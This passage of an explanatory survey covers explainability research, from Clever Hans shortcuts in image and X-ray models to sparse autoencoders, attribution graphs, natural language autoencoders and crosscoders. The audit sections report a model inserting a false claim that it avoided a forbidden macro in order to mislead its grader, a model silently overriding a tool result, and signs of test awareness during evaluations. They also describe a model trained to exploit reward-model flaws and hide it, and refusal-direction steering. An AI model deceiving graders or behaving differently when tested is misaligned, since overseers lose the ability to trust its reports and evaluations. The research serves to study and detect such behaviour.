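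Some similarities had strange sources. In a video of a football player taking a corner kick, part of the similarity between frames came from the corner flag. Part of the similarity between two astronomical tables from old textbooks came from their borders, whereas a network designed for such tables matched the digits. Historians have hardly any labels for these tables, but inspecting a single pair was enough to reveal the problem.

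### Restating an explanation in frequencies

Pixels are not always the most useful units for an explanation. A fine texture covers a whole picture, so a heatmap shows its contribution as a faint haze that is easy to dismiss. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) solved a similar problem for sound and heart recordings, where single moments mean little. A virtual layer converts the input into frequencies and immediately back. The two steps cancel out, so the prediction stays the same, but LRP can now assign relevance to frequencies.

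With only two pixels, the low frequency is what the pixels have in common and the high frequency is how they differ. Suppose a new picture differs from a training picture by 3 at the first pixel and by 1 at the second. The squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10, and 9 of it comes from the first pixel. The low-frequency part is (3 + 1)/√2, whose square is 8, and the high-frequency part is (3 − 1)/√2, whose square is 2, which also add up to 10. So it is true both that 90% of the squared distance comes from the first pixel and that 80% comes from the low frequency.

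*Explanation Space* (2024) objects that the inspection layer is needlessly complicated, and that a simpler approach lets any existing explanation method work with frequencies. This objection is more about convenience than about the results.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts found no trick. But Hans failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questions whose answers the questioner did not know. The horse had been reacting to small changes in the questioner's posture, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts.

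A similar problem occurs in supervised learning. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognised photographs of horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard dataset had a watermark in the lower left corner. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), the classifier identified horses by the watermark and failed when it was missing.

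Labels were part of the cause there, since the watermark helped to predict them. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the same effect in systems with no labels to predict. They compared three detectors, mainly on pictures of factory products. The first measured how far a new picture was from the training pictures. The second used a network to compress and rebuild each picture, and took the difference between the original and the rebuilt version as the anomaly score. The third measured distances in a deep network's representation.

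The team compared LRP heatmaps with the true defects that people had marked in the test pictures. Their "Clever Hans score" is the detection accuracy minus the agreement between the heatmap and the marked area, both out of 100. For wood, the distance-based detector had a detection score of 94.7 but a Clever Hans score of 62.6, so the agreement was about 32. The relevance was mostly on the wood's stripes instead of small holes. The deep detector did worst on toothbrushes, with a detection score of 96.4 and an agreement of about 20. The rebuilding network correctly rejected a contaminated bottle, but because of fine details near the rim instead of the large contamination in the middle.

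A high Clever Hans score can also mean that the heatmap is wrong and the detector is fine, and the score can't distinguish this case from a flawed detector. It was still informative that the three detectors did worst on largely different products, although they had the same training pictures. Averaging their anomaly scores reduced the Clever Hans effect. The average detected slightly fewer defects than the deep detector alone, but its detections were more often based on the defects themselves.

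### Chest X-rays with printed text

Kauffmann and colleagues then extended the work to learned representations in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025. Their August 2024 preprint describes an attempt to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays as if it were early in the pandemic, when few X-rays of patients were available. They combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 535 from a public GitHub collection. The GitHub X-rays came from many sources, and 342 of them showed COVID-19.

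They fed the X-rays to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical pictures and their captions, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting representations. The classifier's accuracy on the test pictures was 88.6%, giving equal weight to the groups with and without COVID-19. It correctly classified all the NIH pictures as not showing COVID-19, but it gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 GitHub pictures (40%) of people without the disease. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool.

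Text annotations printed on the X-rays seem to be the reason. BiLRP showed that when PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 X-rays as similar, much of the similarity came from annotations on both. LRP showed that the classifier used the annotations too. NIH pictures tended to have them in the upper right corner, which the classifier counted as evidence against COVID-19. The GitHub pictures of people without COVID-19 had different annotations, so it often labeled these people as having COVID-19.

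Someone who knew where each picture came from could have found the false alarms by checking the two sources separately, but BiLRP needed neither the sources nor the diagnoses. PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, the widely used general model it is based on, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

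### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

The same team tested CLIP itself and two other general models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. CLIP learns by matching pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by giving similar representations to two altered versions of one picture, such as different crops. The team trained simple classifiers on these representations to distinguish eight types of truck and sixteen types of fish, and compared the results with those of a supervised network of the same design.

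BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks to a logo printed in the corner of both, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. In pictures of fish, all three models matched the people holding the fish, CLIP mostly by their faces and the other two by their bodies. The researchers then measured accuracy on truck pictures that all had a logo added, and on fish pictures with and without people. They also adjusted the pictures with people so that a person's presence no longer helped much to identify the fish.

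| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing because the logo was the only change. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the other models' accuracy hardly fell. CLIP's classifier chose "garbage truck" in 55.1% of its mistakes on these pictures, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

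The fish result is weaker. SimCLR lost about as much accuracy on pictures without people as on pictures with them, and the supervised network lost more on pictures without people, even though its heatmaps focused on the fish. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when people were present. The types of mistake are better evidence. Six kinds of fish appeared with people especially often, and more than 70% of the mistakes by SimCLR and Barlow Twins were wrong predictions of one of these six, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

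### The detector that needed bad pictures

For factory inspection, Kauffmann and colleagues used a simple detector called D2Neighbors. It stores the training pictures of defect-free products and gives a new picture an anomaly score based on its squared distance from the nearest stored pictures. They kept the five of 15 product types on which it did best: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its average F1 score was 0.92. A perfect F1 score is 1, and the score is high only when a detector finds most of the defects and raises few false alarms.

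The pixel heatmaps looked mostly reasonable, with much of the relevance on the defects and some in the background. A virtual layer showed that the background relevance came mainly from high-frequency details, such as specks on a pill or the individual bristles of a toothbrush.

The detector had learned from pictures shrunk by a crude program that kept some pixels and discarded the rest, which leaves a lot of fine speckle. When the team switched to a better program that smooths the picture as it shrinks it, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and F1 fell to 0.80. Without the speckle, all the anomaly scores were lower, so many defective products no longer reached the alarm threshold. A factory might recover some of the loss by lowering the threshold, but it would first have to notice that the better pictures had caused the problem.

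The score for PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. On toothbrushes it fell from 0.89 to 0.64, possibly because smoothing weakened the thin bent bristles the detector needed to find.

The team repaired the detectors by blurring all pictures slightly, in training and in use. With the better shrinking program, D2Neighbors then scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96. To repair CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Removing five raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed about the same, at 85.2%. Removing twenty lowered both to 81.2%.

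Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the representation instead of each system that uses it, since otherwise every new system needs its own repair. This makes sense for flaws that harm every use of the representation, but a version of CLIP less sensitive to text would presumably be worse at tasks such as reading shop signs, and a blur can hide a defect only a few pixels wide. Kauffmann and colleagues reported no similar repair for the X-ray model.

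### Is the method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these effects come more from the learning method than from the data. A method that matches two crops of a picture can succeed by recognising a large person in the middle while barely representing the fish. A method that matches pictures with captions benefits from reading any text in the picture. If they are right, collecting more pictures of the same kind won't help. In a 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues compare this to the original horse, who could have watched any number of calculations without learning arithmetic.

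The best test of whether the method matters is to change it and keep the data the same, as was done with D2Neighbors. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 1, and harmless speckle changes 100 other pixels by 0.1 each. The defect contributes 1 whether the detector adds up plain differences, squares or fourth powers, but the speckle contributes 10, 1 or 0.01 respectively. A detector that uses higher powers should therefore depend less on speckle. After the switch to a different shrinking program, F1 fell by 0.19 with plain differences, 0.12 with squares and 0.08 with fourth powers. The training pictures were identical, so the method affected the size of the drop.

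Differences between CLIP and the other general models are harder to attribute to the training method, because CLIP also learned from different data. The result of the X-ray experiment also seems partly due to the data. Every COVID-19 picture came from GitHub, while 2,552 of the 2,720 training pictures without COVID-19 came from the NIH. Because the team combined the collections this way, any classifier that could recognise the source would have done well in training, and PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to text made the source easy to recognise.

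Other experiments suggest that the data are at fault. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* applied an anomaly detector to the watermarked horse photographs, and its heatmaps gave the watermark higher scores than the horse. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an experiment in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not change the accuracy of some COVID-19 classifiers. These classifiers had been trained first on ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures, and then on COVID-19 data.

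The argument therefore holds for the anomaly detectors but is too strong as a general rule. The method affects which clues a representation keeps, and the data determine which of those clues happen to correlate with the right answer. People influence both. *Position* (2026) argues that human supervision enters "unsupervised" vision models through their data and their learning objectives. For instance, SimCLR's crops favour people in the middle of the picture partly because photographers put them there.

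### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows which parts of an input contributed to an output, but not which features of those parts the network responded to. If it highlights a printed label on an X-ray, the network may be responding to particular letters, a typeface that one hospital uses, or sharp white edges. The heatmap could be the same in each case, but the network would make different mistakes on new images.

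The choice of units in an explanation can also hide a problem. D2Neighbors' pixel heatmaps mostly highlighted real defects, so someone who saw only those might have approved the detector. Its weakness became clear when the explanation used frequencies instead of pixels, but somebody had to think of trying that. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) tries to reduce this guesswork by learning a dictionary of patterns from the data and explaining results in terms of those patterns, though a person still has to work out what each pattern means.

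A person must also judge which clues are legitimate for a given task. Printed text has no bearing on whether a patient has COVID-19, but the words on the side of a fire engine can reasonably be used to identify it. A person in the picture is irrelevant when identifying the species of a fish, but essential for an app that finds photographs of friends. This judgement is especially hard to make for an unsupervised model because its developers may not know what people will use it for.

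When a heatmap suggests that a model uses some clue, the next step is to change the clue, as Pfungst did, and see whether the output changes. Adding a logo to every truck showed that CLIP's classifier used logos, and covering the lungs showed that some X-ray classifiers hardly relied on them. Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, combine the two steps in a procedure for finding and correcting such shortcuts, which they applied to four medical datasets and several kinds of network. Doctors hope to detect conditions such as dementia from speech recordings, but *All I Hear is Noise* found that systematic checks for the Clever Hans effect in this field were still rare in 2026.

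## Reading the internal states of language models

A heatmap highlights part of an input, but researchers have to look at the network's activations to find out what it responded to in that part. Much of this work is on language models. They get most of their abilities from predicting unlabelled text, and nobody specified what their activations should mean.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through many layers, each of which adds to it. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token separately. The model uses the final list for the latest token to predict the next token.

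Reading these lists one number at a time rarely works, because a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. This is probably due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by spreading each concept over many numbers that other concepts also use.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to undo this mixing. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, its input is an activation from one place in the language model. An encoder turns the activation into a longer list of strengths, most of them zero, with one for each feature in a dictionary. Each feature is a list of numbers the same length as the activation. A decoder multiplies each feature by its strength and adds the results, and the sum should be close to the original activation.

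Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the average, over a large body of text, of

‖h − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z<sub>m</sub>),

where h is the activation, D is the dictionary and z is the list of strengths, none of which can be negative. The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength, and λ sets how much it counts.

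Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is exactly 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, and also exactly 5 times the third. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for using the first two features and 0.5 for using only the third, so training favours the third. Every feature must have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the features longer and the strengths smaller.

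The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. A strength of 4.95 instead of 5 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but lowers the penalty by 0.005. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, often between 32 and 150.

Real dictionaries are far larger. In May 2024, Anthropic announced on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, that it had extracted many interpretable features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

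The features have no names when training ends. To name one, researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest, and a person or another language model suggests what the passages have in common. What a feature represents depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have a single feature for the word "bank", while a larger one has separate features for investment banks and river banks.

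### Switching features off and on

Naming a feature based on the passages where it is active relies on a correlation. A feature might be strong whenever a text mentions Texas and still have no effect on what the model writes. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the feature in the middle of a run and letting the remaining layers finish the computation.

Ablation switches a feature off. In the example above, this means subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation. In a real model, this would leave the other features and whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Steering instead adds a multiple of the feature, which strengthens it or switches it on where it was absent. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether it affects anything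 else.

Steering also works with directions from a simple comparison. For example, researchers average a model's activations on requests it refuses, then subtract the average for similar requests it accepts. Adding the resulting "refusal vector" to the activations makes refusals more likely, and removing that direction makes them less likely.

A model may use a feature even if ablating it has no effect, because another feature may carry the same information. Successful steering is good evidence that a direction can influence the output, but it doesn't by itself explain how the model normally produces the behaviour, because a large change along that direction may affect several features at once.

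### From Dallas to Austin

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes later activations from them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

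Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to study than the original. The best version for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident.

Since 50% is not enough to explain a particular answer, the team builds a "local" replacement model for each prompt. It copies the original's attention patterns for that prompt and adds an error term wherever the features miss something. Its outputs then match the original's exactly, although the two models could still reach them in different ways.

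An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes include the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> × w<sub>s→t</sub>,

where a<sub>s</sub> is the strength of s, and w<sub>s→t</sub> measures how much each unit of s contributes to the input of t along all the direct paths between them. Suppose s adds (1, 2) to the activation for each unit of strength, and t reads the activation by multiplying its two numbers by 3 and 1 and adding the results. Then w is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If s has strength 2, the edge is 10. If the only other edge into t is −4, the total is 6, and t becomes active if this is above its threshold.

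Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software removes nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. People then group features with similar meanings by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from similar sentences or worked it out by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features that promote the word "Austin". A second path led from "capital" through features for naming a capital. The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

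The team then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" would not be expected to name California's capital.

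The graphs gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from the successes. The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining why attention moves information where it does. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect that its main effect was on the attention patterns.

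### Turning an activation into text

Features and graphs take skill to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool that explains activations in ordinary sentences instead.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

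‖h − R(t)‖²,

where h is the activation, t is the description and R(t) is the reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns by regression, with the original activation as its target. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

The two models could reduce this error by developing a private code that people can't read. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore starts by training both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 describes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of a piece of text. Later training also penalises the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

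The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Training on summaries typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An NLA also gives researchers a new way to steer a model, by editing the description of its activation. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyme before starting the line that would end with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same opening, about a man who grabs a carrot, and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt activations from the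 original and edited descriptions. Adding the difference between these two activations to the model's own activation made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, though some of the lines made little sense.

That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made the word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When they edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't name any number, so it had presumably changed how the model represented the reward. However, small changes to the prompt could remove the original behaviour.

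### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. This led the team to suspect that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They found such examples in the training data, which is convincing confirmation because it didn't depend on the NLA being right.

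In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone.

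An audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying case. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. According to the NLA descriptions, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model's output mentioned no such intent.

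The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and produced a description for each token. Another AI model then checked whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in the descriptions for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, and for 16% of cases in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

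The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness moved the rate in the expected direction.

These checks support comparisons between kinds of text, but the percentages depend on how many tokens the team sampled. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, the chance that at least one did would be 26% with 50 descriptions but only 6% with 10. Sampling can also miss relevant passages. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand seldom included the passage where it said so.

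The "awareness" category is also broad, and includes the description "Consistent with swebench task format". A model can recognise a well-known type of programming problem without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty, so the 26% is weaker evidence of suspicion than it may seem.

### Comparing two versions of a model

To review an update to a program, programmers usually read a "diff", a list of the lines that changed, rather than the whole program. For a language model, subtracting the old version's weights from the new version's gives billions of small numbers that nobody can interpret. The nearest thing to a readable diff comes from a crosscoder, which compares the features that the two versions use.

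Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that receives activations from both models as they process the same text. It produces a single list of strengths, but each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. Training minimises the average of

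‖h<sub>A</sub> − ĥ<sub>A</sub>‖² + ‖h<sub>B</sub> − ĥ<sub>B</sub>‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>(‖d<sub>i,A</sub>‖ + ‖d<sub>i,B</sub>‖),

where ĥ<sub>A</sub> and ĥ<sub>B</sub> are the reconstructions, z<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature i, and d<sub>i,A</sub> and d<sub>i,B</sub> are its directions in the two models.

The penalty depends on the length of both directions. If a feature has strength 5 and both its directions have length 1, its penalty is 10λ. If the feature helps rebuild only model B's activations, shrinking its direction in model A to zero halves the penalty. After training, researchers can compare the two lengths. Similar lengths mean that the models share the feature, and a length near zero in one model suggests that only the other has it.

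The team compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model that Anthropic had trained further to produce it. Of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 belonged only to the base model, and a similar number only to the finished one. Some made sense, such as base model features that represented conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers had picked out these examples, and most of the features found in only one model were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to be active more often and to mix several meanings.

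Nearly all the shared features had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand did not. The team suspected that the finished model was using old concepts in new ways. Looking only for new features would miss such changes.

Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions of a model, or models with different designs. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used them to follow features through snapshots of a model taken during training. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared ordinary small models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token.

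When the weights are secret, researchers can still compare outputs. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model reads many pairs of responses to the same prompts and proposes differences in behaviour. In one comparison, the method matched one based on sparse autoencoders in many respects and found more general differences.

None of these methods is as complete as a diff of a program, which lists every changed line whether or not it ever runs. A crosscoder can find only changes that affect activations on the texts it receives. If further training makes a model misbehave in response to a rare phrase that never appears in those texts, the crosscoder will probably miss the change.

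### Planting an answer to find

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, crosscoders and NLAs all learn mainly by reconstructing activations or MLP outputs. Like the models they are meant to explain, they learn without labels that give the right interpretation. The activation (3, 4) had two perfect descriptions, and the sparsity penalty favoured one of them. As with clustering, the data did not determine which description to prefer, so the result depended on a criterion that someone chose.

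A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from activations that researchers have labeled. Probes often outperform sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts, but they can't discover a concept that nobody thought to label. Other tools need neither labels nor a trained interpreter. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for instance, uses the model's own derivatives to find the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say a given word later.

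Another option is to train a model to hide something and test whether an investigator can find it. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented research about 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It then taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and hide that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly scored such recipes higher. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate the model and find the single motive behind its odd habits.

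Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. According to Anthropic, agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA's own training did not include the invented research, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it probably inherited some knowledge of the research.

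That is a clear improvement, though the agents still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The result also depended on which part of the model the activations came from. NLA descriptions of activations from just before the middle mentioned the exploitation of reward models. Descriptions of activations from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but not the motive that connected them. An investigator studying an ordinary model would have no planted answer to check against, and so might not notice that the motive was missing.

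## How far internal readings and written reasoning can be trusted

Even without a planted answer to check against, investigators can test their readings of a language model indirectly. If a sparse autoencoder finds the features a model really uses, a second one trained on the same data should find them too. Rewording a text without changing its meaning shouldn't change the reading much. If a reading identifies a cause, investigators should be able to use it to predict what happens when someone alters that cause. Similar doubts apply to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which looks like an explanation people can read without special tools.

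### Different starting points, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on activations from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

A program then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. It measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7, both for the directions that detect the feature and for those that rebuild the activation. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features,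 trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

More training runs helped only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were understandable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some features that people could interpret.

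The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. It was higher for autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty than for those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders trained with a penalty had found that more than 90% of features were shared. But researchers usually want large dictionaries for large models, where the overlap was lowest.

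Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

The unstable features contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so the team compensated by switching off four unstable features for every stable one. Switching off the stable features still damaged the predictions much more. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns in text. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring", a fragment of a word, for 38.9% of the unstable features and only 11.3% of the stable ones.

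Unstable features can also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one autoencoder has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No cosine between the two sets is above 2/3, so by the 0.7 standard no feature in one matches a feature in the other. Yet each set is three perpendicular directions in the same three-dimensional space, so either can describe any point in it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space spanned by the unstable features was much more reproducible than the features themselves. The rotated factors behind the pictures of a cup are ambiguous in the same way.

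One remedy is to train several autoencoders and trust the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from recurring features and, after brief further training, found that they reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. A convincing label is a much weaker reason to trust a feature than recurrence. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoder features received plausible automatic descriptions even when the language models had random weights and had learned nothing.

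### Features that only just make the list

Attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another, can also mispredict the effect of a change when the autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. A standard graph assumes that the same features stay selected. Suppose the autoencoder keeps two features and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9, so the third feature has strength 0. A researcher then switches off a feature in the previous layer, which lowers the second score to 2.8. The third feature now ranks above the second, so its strength rises to 2.9 and the second's falls to 0. The graph instead predicts that the second feature's strength will fall only to 2.8 and the third's will stay at 0.

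Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in five public pairs of autoencoders for neighbouring layers of small models. Switching off one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change.

Li scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means an exact prediction and 1 means no better than predicting no change. On the main pair of autoencoders, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, which is not much better than predicting no change. Li then added the predicted changes to all the scores and selected the top features again, which reduced the error to 0.121.

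This apparent improvement did not carry over to the model's behaviour. Li put the predicted features back into the model to test how well they forecast its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The new graph did worse than the standard one, because the features entering and leaving the selection added up to a larger change than the one in the model itself. In the example, too, the scores barely changed, and the large jumps came from the rule of keeping two features. A graph can therefore become less accurate about the model even as it describes the autoencoder more accurately.

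The 0.739 figure is for switching a feature off completely in small models, using autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features. Weakening a feature by 10% changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases. With an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, features crossing zero accounted for just 5% of the change. Researchers can also avoid the problem by using the graph only to decide which interventions to try, then rerunning the model with each one and checking the result.

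### When a synonym changes the reading

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether readings stay the same when the wording changes. In their opening example, the strongest features for a sentence about growing a "culture" concern pathogens. After a slight rewording, they concern workplace culture. A safety filter based on these features would block the first request and allow the second.

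The researchers tested autoencoders and transcoders for five families of open models. In the mildest test they replaced one word with a synonym, and in the most severe they had a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 strongest features before and after the change, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with 10 features in common contain 30 different features in total, so they score 10/30, or 0.33.

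After one word was replaced with a synonym, the average score across layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the tool, which means about 11 to 18 of the 20 features were kept. After a full rephrasing, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or about 5 to 14 features. Other rewordings could lower the score further, since this kind of test covers only the sentences that were tried.

Some of the instability probably comes from the models themselves. Replacing a single word also changed the underlying model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. If a model interprets "culture" in a different sense after the rewording, a faithful reading should change too.

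To find out how much of the fault lies with the tools, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification. For an autoencoder, the specification is

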